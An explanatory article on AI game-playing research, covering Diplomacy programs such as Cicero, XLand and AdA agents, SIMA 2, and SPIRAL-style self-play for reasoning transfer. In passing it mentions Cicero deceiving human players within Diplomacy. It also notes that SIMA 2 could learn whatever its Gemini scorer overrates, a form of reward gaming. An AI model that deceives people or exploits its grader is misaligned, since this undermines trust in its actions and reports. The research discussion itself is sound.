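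Randomising gives only partial protection. Against two players who always show tails, someone who shows heads half the time loses an average of one chip per round, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller loss. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This condition doesn't cover two opponents who both change strategy, which they can do without agreeing to cooperate.

In two-player zero-sum games, having several equilibria is harmless. The first player in Kuhn poker, for example, can use any equilibrium strategy and lose no more than 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. With more players, it matters which equilibrium the others have in mind, and the rules don't determine which one that is.

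Self-play can still work without a guarantee. Bakhtin and colleagues note that similar methods have worked well in six-player poker. Diplomacy is a harder test because players depend much more on each other's cooperation.

### Diplomacy from scratch

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18 of them. Everyone writes orders for their units and reveals them at the same time. A unit usually needs support from another unit to drive an enemy out, and the supporting unit can belong to a different player. In the full game, players negotiate privately before each turn, but they don't have to keep their promises. "No-press" Diplomacy leaves out the negotiations.

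If the game ends in a draw, Bakhtin and colleagues divide the points by the squares of the players' supply centres:

score of player *i* = *C*ᵢ² / Σ *C*ⱼ²

If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. If the draw were split equally, each would get a third, and the player with 17 centres would have less reason to take more. The designers had to decide what a result was worth, as with draws in noughts and crosses.

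A player with many units often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. DORA, a program trained by Bakhtin and colleagues, uses one network to propose promising combinations and another to estimate the value of positions. It looks one turn ahead and estimates an equilibrium among the proposals. It then tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and, if the new combination would do better, adds it to the proposals.

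This last step matters because good orders can be very hard to find. In one position, France was doing well, but exactly two combinations of orders would let Austria dislodge a key unit. A random choice had about a one in a million chance of finding either one.

DORA learned only by playing against itself. It became superhuman in a popular two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. This version has the same map and nearly all the same rules as the full game, so the number of possible orders was evidently manageable.

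In seven-player Diplomacy, DORA's results depended on which programs it played with. A single program that had learned from human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA also did poorly against six programs that had learned from human games.

If DORA had simply been a weak player, the single outsider should have done well against six copies of it. Since each program struggled among players of the other kind, Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the two had probably settled on incompatible equilibria. The experiment does not prove this, because neither program had necessarily reached an equilibrium, and the human-like players were programs, not people. Still, incompatible equilibria are what we would expect from the game of heads and tails.

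The researchers also applied much the same learning method to a network that had first learned from human games. The resulting program beat several earlier ones based on human data by a wide margin, so the method could produce a strong seven-player program when it started from examples of human play.

### Cicero: planning and talking like a person

Starting from human games is not enough by itself, because further self-play can gradually lead a program away from human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), by much the same team, keeps the connection during planning. The program chooses the policy that maximises

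Σ *π*(*a*) *q*(*a*) − *λ* × *D*(*π*, human)

where "human" is a network trained to predict what people would do, and *λ* sets how closely the program must follow it. This has the same form as the last step of Ataraxos's search. Ataraxos stays close to its own network and to random play, both of which it can produce without outside help. The Diplomacy program needs a record of human games.

In the game of heads and tails, such a record would solve the problem. If it showed that each of the other players chooses tails 90% of the time, choosing tails would win an average of 0.16 chips per round, and choosing heads would lose 1.44. Self-play could not supply that 90%, because it describes the other players rather than the game. In a no-press Diplomacy tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, two versions of the human-anchored program had higher average scores than every other participant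 who played more than two games.

Meta's Cicero, which the company presented in *Science* in 2022, extended this approach to the full game with negotiation. Before each turn, it predicts what every player is likely to do, given the board and the conversation so far. It then looks for orders that do well against those predictions without straying too far from human play. A language model writes messages to fit the resulting plan, which includes moves for both Cicero and the player it is talking to. Other programs filter out messages that are nonsensical or would give away too much.

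The language model learned from the messages in about 40,000 online games between people. Self-play would have been a poor substitute, because two copies of a program might invent a private code for arranging attacks that a human player would not understand or have any reason to trust.

Cicero played 40 games in an online Diplomacy league. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* reports that Cicero's creator described it as a human-level player, so it had not shown the superiority over the best specialists that Ataraxos has in Stratego. The league's turns also lasted only a few minutes, which left little time for long negotiations, and the opponents did not know they were playing a program.

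It is unclear how much conversation contributed to Cicero's wins. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) examined about two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero usually outplayed the people but was less good at persuasion and deception, so its wins seem to have come mainly from its orders. A program that wins this way has learned to fit in with human players well enough to avoid being isolated, which is a smaller achievement than learning to persuade them.

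### General language models at the same table

Later researchers have started from language models, which have already learned a good deal about people from ordinary text. In 2025, Xu and colleagues presented *DipLLM*, a language model with extra training for no-press Diplomacy. It chooses orders one unit at a time instead of choosing among all the combinations at once. They report that it outperformed Cicero's no-press play using 1.5% as much training data. The comparison was between programs, so it doesn't show how well DipLLM would do among human players.

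Duffy, Paech and colleagues tested language models with no extra training in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, also from 2025. Their text description of the board was clear enough for a fairly small model, with 24 billion adjustable numbers, to finish full games with negotiation. Larger models generally played better. The models hadn't practised Diplomacy against themselves, and what they knew about alliances and broken promises came from text that people had written. They mostly played against other language models that had learned from similar text, so their shared habits may have made cooperation easier than it would be with human strangers.

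## XLand and SIMA: training one agent on many games

Most of the programs described so far trained on the same game they later played. Another approach is to train one program on many games, in the hope that it will learn something general enough to play a game it has never seen. Researchers usually call such a program an agent, because it observes its surroundings and acts in them.

### How many levels an agent needs

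A new level of a familiar video game is about the easiest test of this idea. In 2018 researchers commonly trained and tested agents on the same levels, so a high score could mean that the agent had memorised them. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun to measure this problem. A character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the game, and the coin is the only reward. A computer generates the levels, so the supply is practically unlimited.

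The researchers trained agents for the same length of time on different numbers of levels, then tested them on new levels. The table shows what percentage of levels the agents solved with a smaller and a larger network.

| Training levels | Smaller network: training levels | Smaller network: new levels | Larger network: training levels | Larger network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
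| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

After training on 100 levels, the agents solved nearly all of those levels but only two thirds of new ones. The larger network needed about 4,000 training levels to nearly close the gap. In a maze game, where the agent saw only the nearby squares and had to remember where it had been, the gap was still 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared at about 128,000.

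A person who has played a few levels of CoinRun can usually manage the next one, so these are large numbers for such a small change. The new levels also came from the same generator as the old ones, which always put the coin at the far right, so an agent that had only learned to run right could score as well as one that looked for the coin.

### Moving a trained network to another board game

Transferring to a different game is a harder test, and an AlphaZero network fits only one size of board. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues avoided this size limit by using networks that apply the same calculations at every point of the board, whatever its size. They matched the inputs that have the same meaning in both games, such as the grid that marks the first player's pieces, and copied the trained weights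 to the new game's network.

Each network trained for 20 hours with a method like AlphaZero's. The researchers then moved it to a new game or variant, where it played 300 games against a network that had trained on that game.

Networks trained on small boards often won more than half their games on larger boards without further training, and sometimes won all of them. This is probably partly because games on a small board take less computing, so these networks had completed more training in their 20 hours. Networks trained on large boards usually won less than half their games on small boards. When the shape of the board or the winning condition changed, most networks won almost no games.

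Most transfers between different games also had win rates close to zero. The main exception was a network trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi. It won 97% of its games of full shogi.

Soemers and colleagues then gave each transferred network another 20 hours of training on the new game, the same amount its opponent had received there. The earlier training often made little difference. It generally helped when both games involved trying to complete a line of pieces, sometimes a great deal.

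Transfer could also do lasting harm. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex, where only diagonal connections count, and then moved to Hex often won far fewer than half their games, even after retraining. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the connection rules may be too different. They also point out that some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in a draw, which is impossible in Hex, so the network's estimates of who is winning may have been badly wrong from the start.

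### XLand: a generator of games

Each of these experiments moved a network from one game to one other game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) instead describes agents that DeepMind trained on hundreds of thousands of games. The games take place in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. Each has two or three players and lasts about two minutes.

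A program puts together each task from three parts:

- The world is a landscape of floors and ramps. It contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours, and each player has a gadget that can either freeze an object or briefly remove an object or player.
- The game gives each player a goal, built from simple relations such as holding an object, seeing a player or being near something.
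- The other players are usually agents from earlier training, which may be helpful, hostile or merely in the way.

Goals combine these relations with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for instance, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". A more complicated goal might be:

(black pyramid on orange floor) or (black pyramid near yellow sphere)

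A player scores a point for every moment its goal is true, up to 900 in a game. There are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games if each goal has three alternatives with three relations each, chosen from about 200 possible relations.

The agent receives its goal along with the view from where it is standing. It doesn't see its score, so it has to judge from the scene whether it has succeeded. In one test with a goal like the one above, the agent picked up the pyramid and looked for a way to the orange floor. It then saw a yellow sphere and took the pyramid to it instead.

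### Choosing tasks at the edge of the agent's ability

If the generator picked tasks at random, many would be too easy or too hard for the agent to learn anything from. The training therefore tries out each proposed task first. Both the agent and a player that presses buttons at random play it ten times, and the task has to meet three conditions. With example thresholds from Stooke and colleagues, these are:

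1. P(agent's score > 450) < 0.1
2. P(agent's score > random player's score + 2) > 0.9
3. Random player's average score < 5

With only ten plays, the first condition means that the agent never scores above 450, and the second means that it beats the random player by more than two points every time. Suppose the agent scores between 40 and 200, and the random player never scores more than 3. The agent can do the task but not well, so it trains on it. A single score of 600 would mean the task was too easy, and a single score of zero would mean it was too hard.

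As the agent improves, tasks that were too hard start to be selected and easier ones drop out. The thresholds change too. The researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a better one, slightly altering the copy's thresholds. In one experiment, training without this selection of tasks lowered the agent's score on its weaker tasks by about 65%.

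Early in training, an agent that achieved its goal then earned a reward for undoing it, then for achieving it again, and so on. This encouraged it to move things around instead of standing still.

### Results on new XLand tasks

Stooke and colleagues tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks it had not trained on. It scored at least one point in 95% of them. The rest turned out to be impossible, often because they required the agent to make an opponent hold something.

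One point out of 900 is a very low standard. A better measure is the agent's score on 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points, at least 65% of what a perfect player could score.

Some of the agent's behaviour looked inventive. In one task, it had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp leading to it, a situation the training generator never produced. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may have been looking for a hidden ramp, or may have had a habit of throwing things around when it didn't know what to do.

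The agent's play was less impressive in a version of rock-paper-scissors. Each player scores by holding a sphere, unless the opponent's sphere beats it. The opponent always went for the yellow sphere, which purple beats. The agent often scored by stealing the yellow sphere, but it did not deliberately look for the purple one. It had a good general method for dealing with a rival, but it apparently missed the simple strategy of choosing the sphere that beats the opponent's.

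The trained network was also a good starting point for learning new tasks. Practicing a new task for 100 million steps, which took about half an hour, could greatly improve its score, while an untrained network often failed completely. This is much clearer evidence that a trained network can be reused than any from AlphaZero.

But the hand-made tasks use the same shapes, colours, relations and controls as the rest, and objects obey the same physics in every task. The layout, the other players and the goal change, but the agent is always told its goal. An XLand agent therefore has little need to work out new rules.

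### AdA: learning the rules over several attempts

In 2023, DeepMind presented XLand's successor, AdA (short for "adaptive agent"), which does have to work out rules. In its version of XLand, objects can change when they touch. One rule might turn a black pyramid and a yellow sphere into a purple cube, and another might make a different pair disappear. The agent is given a goal, such as getting a purple cube, but some or all of the rules may be hidden, so it has to experiment.

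AdA gets several attempts at each task, and the world returns to its starting state after each one. Its memory carries over between attempts, and training rewards good results across all of them. AdA can therefore do better overall by using the first attempt to find out which objects combine, even if that ruins the attempt. AdA's network weights do not change during a test, so any improvement between attempts comes from its memory.

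AdA's curriculum, like the first XLand's, favours tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. DeepMind reported that AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did. AdA goes further than any of the board-game programs because it can learn an unfamiliar rule from a few attempts instead of millions of games. But the rules are all of one kind, and the same generator produces the training and test tasks. AdA has learned how to investigate XLand, and it is unclear how much of that would help elsewhere.

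### SIMA 2: commercial games and a language model

Commercial video games differ from each other much more than XLand tasks do, because different companies made them. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes an agent trained on seven such games and three research environments. The agent sees the screen and controls the keyboard and mouse, as a human player would, and a user tells it what to do.

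SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google's language model, trained further on recordings of people playing games. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to some of the recordings so the agent would learn to connect words with actions. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program could check.

Gemini gives the agent a broad understanding of language and images. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent works out that it should look for a red one. It can follow instructions in French or Mandarin, although its gameplay training was in English. It also recognises a tree from a rough sketch.

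The team tested SIMA 2 on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft. Neither game was part of its gameplay training. Its success rates were more than 10 percentage points higher than those of its predecessor, SIMA 1. It succeeded at least once on 26 of the Minecraft tasks, while SIMA 1 did so on only two.

These games overlap with what the agent was trained on. ASKA involves gathering, crafting and building, like several of the training games, and Gemini had already learned a lot about Minecraft from the large amount of material on the internet. The team chose Minecraft partly to test whether the agent could use this knowledge.

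People with general gaming experience who had never played these games succeeded in about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team suggests that the agent is approaching this level but warns against comparing the two directly, because people more often failed by running out of time, while the agent explored badly.

The human figures come only from first attempts. The team found that people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. SIMA 2 has a fairly short memory, so even if it matched people's first attempts, it might not match their later ones.

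The agent got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-based game with an unfamiliar suction tool. It used the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" to work out that it had to hold down the mouse button. A person gave it instructions throughout, so this shows that it could carry out instructions in a new game but doesn't show that it could decide for itself what to do.

### When Gemini sets the tasks and scores the attempts

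SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human demonstrations. One Gemini model proposes a task that seems achievable in the current situation. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

The agent at first passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks. After several rounds of training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

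The same Gemini scorer that guided the training also produced these results. If the scorer overrated certain behaviour, the agent would learn that behaviour and score higher. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions to agree with human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

In a separate, more convincing test, a person again told the agent what to do. After practising tasks that Gemini chose, the agent got much further through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings than the original SIMA 2, and built a shelter within an hour.

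Gemini chose the individual tasks, but the researchers decided their overall purpose. They had instructed it to concentrate on skills that help a player progress in the game, such as gathering and building.

### Odysseus: five levels of Super Mario Land

In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much narrower kind of training. They took a small general model that handles text and images and trained it with reinforcement learning on the first five levels of Super Mario Land. The reward was the distance Mario moved to the right.

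On those five levels, the model's average progress rose from 270 to 1,512, out of a possible 2,316. The best of the larger general models in the comparison, GLM-4.6V, averaged 513.

The gains elsewhere were smaller.

| Where Odysseus played | Improvement over the original model |
|---|---|
| Training levels, from the start | 459% |
| Training levels, from 50 other positions | 32% |
| Five other levels of the same game | 42% |
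| All 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. | 23% |

The gap between the first two rows suggests that much of the improvement depended on situations the model had practised. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the other positions may have been harder or left less of the level to cover. But the model also did better in a second Mario game it had not practised, so at least some of what it learned carried over.

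The five other levels were not entirely new to the model. Before reinforcement learning, it had trained on about 5,000 images from videos of all ten levels, with commentary from a stronger model. This preparation alone did not improve its play, but it made the later training more effective. Super Mario Bros. is therefore the cleaner test, although it also involves running right and jumping over obstacles, and the original model was poor at Super Mario Land.

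### Pretraining and play

SIMA 2 and Odysseus both had pretraining, the earlier training on large amounts of text and images that gives a general model its knowledge. Pretraining alone is not enough to play well. The SIMA Team gave two ordinary Gemini models carefully written instructions and tested them in SIMA 2's ten training environments, where the models succeeded in only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks.

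Pretraining makes practice more productive. Shi and colleagues compared their pretrained model with a network that learned one part of Super Mario Land from scratch. That network needed about twice as much practice to reach a similar standard, even after the researchers cut its choice of button combinations from 22 to eight. In this case, pretraining reduced the practice needed but did not enable anything that practice alone could not achieve.

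Gemini's pretraining may matter more in unfamiliar games. SIMA 1 had also trained on gameplay from many games, but it learned language only from descriptions of that gameplay, and in ASKA it could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object. It had trouble recognising a campfire that looked different from those it had seen before. SIMA 2 spotted the campfire from a distance and walked over to it. Gemini's pretraining data presumably included many campfires, which may have helped.

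Both models showed little sign of improving at anything else after training on games. Odysseus scored about the same as the model it was trained from on three general tests, two of which cover mathematics or science. SIMA 2 scored lower than the Gemini model it started from, by 8% in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. The SIMA Team calls these losses modest, but the drop in science is large. Neither project was meant to improve reasoning outside games. Some later work was, and its training on simple games has reportedly improved mathematics.

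Comparing SIMA 1 with SIMA 2 cannot show how much pretraining contributes, because SIMA 2 was also trained on an extra game and with reinforcement learning. A better experiment would train two networks of the same design on the same gameplay, only one of them pretrained, and test both on a game released after the pretraining ended.

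## SPIRAL: whether language models trained on games reason better elsewhere

SPIRAL is a method that aims to improve language models' general reasoning by training them on simple games. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small model on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a trading game. The model's average score on eight tests, most of them in mathematics, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no mathematics problems.

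This is surprising, because chess lessons seem to do little for children's mathematics. One explanation is that training on games gave the model habits of reasoning that are useful elsewhere. Another is that the model already had most of the ability, and the training only changed how it presented its answers or which methods it tried first.

### One model plays both sides

In the trading game, two players exchange five resources, such as wheat and gold, which each player values differently. A trade can leave both better off, but the designers made the game zero-sum in training by scoring it as a draw or as a win for one player and a loss for the other.

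A turn works the same way in all three games:

1. The model reads a text description of the game so far and of its own role.
2. It writes out its reasoning and then its move.
3. A program extracts the move, updates the game and passes the turn to the same model in the other role.

The only reward comes at the end, when each role receives +1, 0 or −1. Training then makes the model's responses more likely if the game went better than usual for that role, and less likely if it went worse. To judge this, the program keeps a running average of results, the baseline *b*, for each role in each game. After a result *R*, it calculates

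*b* ← 0.95*b* + 0.05*R*

*A* = *R* − *b*

and *A*, the advantage, sets the size and direction of the change. Training moves the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, in the direction

Σ *A* × ∇ ln *π*(*y*)

Here *y* is a complete response, including the reasoning, and *π*(*y*) is the probability the model gave it. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change in *θ* that raises this probability fastest. The sum covers every response by both players.

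Suppose the first player at noughts and crosses has been averaging +0.3, so the second has been averaging −0.3.

| Result | First player's advantage | Second player's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First player wins | +0.67 | −0.67 |
| Draw | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Second player wins | −1.24 | +1.24 |

An upset changes the model almost twice as much as an expected win, and a draw counts as a small failure for the first player. Michie's revised program also judged results against a running average. SPIRAL needs a separate average for each role. The two players' results always add up to zero, so a shared average would stay close to zero and make almost no difference.

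### How the model stopped reasoning

When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model stopped writing out its reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none within 100 to 200 training steps, until it gave bare answers such as "bet". Around step 150, its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, responses stayed around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and scores improved.

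Liu and colleagues blame the noise in the updates. The first player wins some games of noughts and crosses only because it moves first. Without a baseline, each of those games strengthens the winner's reasoning and weakens the loser's, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Once nearly all the responses are short and alike, training has few differences to learn from, which may be why the updates shrank almost to zero after step 200.

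The experiment shows that the baselines prevent the collapse, but it doesn't explain why the noise favours short responses. The reward permits short responses because it depends only on who wins and doesn't require reasoning.

### Scores in mathematics and science

Six of the eight tests cover mathematics, from school problems to competition questions. The other two are GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The table shows average scores before training, after training to imitate expert games, and after SPIRAL.

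| Model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL | Gain from SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

For the imitation runs, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the smaller models learned to copy its play in 25,000 wins. This alone gave Qwen3-4B-Base more than half of SPIRAL's improvement. Doubling the number of examples did not raise its average further. Repeating the SPIRAL training with three random seeds gave 44.5% again, plus or minus about half a point, so the result does not depend on a single run.

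The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model. The three that gained most are base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has had that training, and the DeepSeek model, which had already been trained to reason, gained less. Liu and colleagues also tried an instruct version of Qwen3-4B. They report a gain of nearly two points, but the eight individual scores they list average 74.3% before and 75.3% after, a gain of one point.

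It is less clear that the variety of games matters. Training on just one game took Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4% with Kuhn poker, 41.3% with noughts and crosses and 40.0% with the trading game. Training on both poker and noughts and crosses gave 41.3%, lower than poker alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model carried over three habits: working through cases, calculating expected values and recognising patterns. They used GPT-4.1, another language model, to look for these habits in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions.

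Similar percentages don't show that the habit came from the games, because working through cases is common in mathematics. A model can also show a habit and still reason incorrectly. In the paper's mathematics example of an expected value calculation, the model multiplies the averages of several numbers as if they were independent. The numbers are rearrangements of a fixed set of six, so they depend on each other and the method is not valid in general.

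### Games the model had not practised

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base, before and after SPIRAL training, on three new games. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid to collect apples. In Pig Dice, a player keeps rolling to collect points but loses the turn's points if they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player tries to mislead another about which statement is true. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

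| Game | Base model | Instruct model | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average, including the three training games | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

The base model lost 99.8% of its games of Pig Dice, probably because it failed to give usable moves. Bad judgement alone is unlikely to explain so many losses. In noughts and crosses, it won 17.5% of its games against Gemini, while a program that moved at random won 24.5%. At the start of training, games of noughts and crosses lasted an average of 1.69 moves, although a win takes at least five. Some of the early training must therefore have taught the model just to finish a game.

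The instruct model is a fairer comparison because it can already follow the rules. SPIRAL's average is only 1.9 points higher.

Harder versions of the training games give better evidence of transfer. They included noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board, Kuhn poker with five cards and trading with eight resources. The imitation model's average win rate fell from 39.1% on the original games to 18.4% on the harder ones, while SPIRAL's fell from 47.1% to 36.1%. Both models had learned to complete the original games, so SPIRAL's advantage is unlikely to come from format alone. The harder versions keep the same general aims and types of move, so this is near transfer.

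### Rewarding abstract reasoning

A model can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, which is no help in mathematics. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, tried to favour reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. Their method has GPT-4 read the model's reasoning and changes SPIRAL's advantage to

new advantage = *A* × *φ* + 0.2 × *ψ*

The first score, *φ*, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning uses general concepts, reusable structure and appeals to principles. The second, *ψ*, runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays consistent during the game. If a win has an advantage of 0.7 and GPT-4's ratings give *φ* = 0.5 and *ψ* = 0.75, the new advantage is 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.5.

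Oddly, the formula gives a loss its full penalty when the reasoning is perfectly abstract but no penalty when the reasoning is tied entirely to the game, because *φ* is then zero.

Stratagem raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 20%, a gain of only three correct answers on a 30-question test. On AMC 2023, another competition, Stratagem scored 60%, the base model scored 50%, and Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL scored 45%.

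However, Liu and colleagues published scores for SPIRAL that were about the same as Stratagem's, with 19.7% on AIME 2024 and 61.6% on AMC 2023. Some of the difference between the two sets of SPIRAL scores may come from testing, since Liu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each of these questions. But Feng and colleagues used SPIRAL's official code and scored below the untrained model on AMC, so SPIRAL's gains may be hard to reproduce.

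### Generating more games

*GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) increases the number of games instead. A language model wrote new games within templates based on the three in SPIRAL. It supplied the functions for things like checking whether a move is legal and who has won, but it could not change the code that hands out rewards. A second model then wrote its own version of each game from the description alone, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games. Together with the original three, they gave 163 variants with different rules or sizes. Another 173 variants changed only how the text presents the game, such as the marks on the board, for a total of 336.

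With so many variants, the model meets each one only a few times, which is too few for SPIRAL's running averages. GameSmith combines the results of the same game in the current batch with a prediction from earlier games that share some of its features:

baseline = (*K* × batch average + 4 × prediction) / (*K* + 4)

*K* is the number of other plays of the same game and role in the batch. If four other plays average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3. With more plays, the batch average gets more weight. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good the position was before each move.

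Before self-play, the models learned to imitate Qwen3-32B playing the new games. As a control, other copies learned to imitate Qwen3-32B solving ordinary reasoning problems, using the same amount of training text. The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and keeping track of objects.

| Model | Before | Imitating ordinary problems | Imitating games | Games, then self-play |
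|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1% | 53.7% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3% | 61.8% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from imitating the larger model. For Qwen3-4B-Base, imitating it on games gives only 1.7 points more than imitating it on ordinary problems, and for Mistral-Nemo it gives 5.8 points less. Self-play then adds between 0.3 and 2.8 points. However, the ordinary problems needed answers that people had checked, while the games are scored automatically, so training on games could still take less human work.

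The variety of games seems to have helped. With the amount of text held constant, increasing the number of game families from four to 23 raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 59.1% to 63.5%. Adding more recorded play from the same families made little difference beyond about 1,000 examples.

### Learning from Snake and rotating objects

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two tasks using both images and text. In Snake, it chose the best and worst next moves for one of two competing snakes. In the other task, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned 1 point and the correct format earned 0.1. A separate program generated the Snake positions, so, unlike SPIRAL, this was not self-play.

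Xie and colleagues report that the training improved scores on mathematics questions with pictures, by more on average than a rival model gained from training on mathematics itself. The prompts may explain part of the improvement, because they included hints written by GPT-4o, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating its distance along the grid. The training therefore included some mathematics along with the game, as did the American chess lessons that pointed out links with graphing.

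The model's total score on seven Atari games it had not practised rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pacman, a game with large scores, accounted for 700 of the 998 extra points. The model improved in five games, scored the same in Pong and dropped from 9 points to 0 in Breakout.

### Did the games teach the model anything new?

The main objection to these results is that reinforcement learning may draw out skills that a model already has. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) gave evidence for this by training a Qwen model on mathematics problems with random rewards. The model's score on MATH-500, one of the tests used for SPIRAL, rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when the rewards depended on correct answers. Random rewards did little for Llama models. The paper's explanation is that training strengthened the Qwen model's existing and useful habit of working through problems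 in programming code.

SPIRAL's results partly fit this objection. Qwen base models gained the most, and the instruct models gained little. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems raised its average by 12.0 points, SPIRAL raised it by 10.5, and mathematics followed by SPIRAL raised it by only 14.1. The two kinds of training may draw on much the same skills, although gains also get harder as scores rise.

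Other results count against the simplest version of the objection, that the model only learned how to format its answers. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the base model saw sample questions and answers before the test, which should have made the format clear. The SPIRAL-trained model saw no samples and still scored 9.5 and 11.3 points higher. Octothinker also gained 8.0 points, so the effect is not limited to Qwen models.

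Liu and colleagues also trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base at Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. The copy trained against a Mistral model scored 29.6% on reasoning and the one trained against a Gemini model scored 33.4%, both below the untrained model's 34.0%. Both had practised the same game in the same format as the self-play model, which reached 43.4%, so practice with the format was evidently not enough. However, the copy facing Gemini was winning none of its games at step 16. When every result is the same, the baseline cancels out the reward, so that copy may have had less to learn from.

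To test the effect of formatting, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the moves from their games with the reasoning removed, and its average score fell from 45.5% to 28.8%. This isn't a clean test either, because the examples also taught the model to answer without thinking, which hurts performance in mathematics.

### Better answers and new abilities

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) looked more closely at what reinforcement learning changes. Its models trained on mathematics, and in one case also on programming, but not on games. A Qwen model and a Gemma model trained on the same 48,000 mathematics problems both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Transfer therefore depended on the combination of model, training data and test, which is a good reason to be cautious about any result from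 a single family of models.

They also gave the models up to 1,024 attempts at each question. If a model solves a question with probability *R* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *R*)ᴺ

Suppose a base model solves one question half the time and another 1% of the time. It averages 25.5% on a single attempt but is almost certain to solve both within 1,024 attempts. If training raises the first probability to 90% and lowers the second to zero, the single-attempt average rises to 45%, but the model can no longer solve the second question.

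Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the Qwen model rarely solved before training, the model's success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34.0% to 51.0% within 1,024 attempts.

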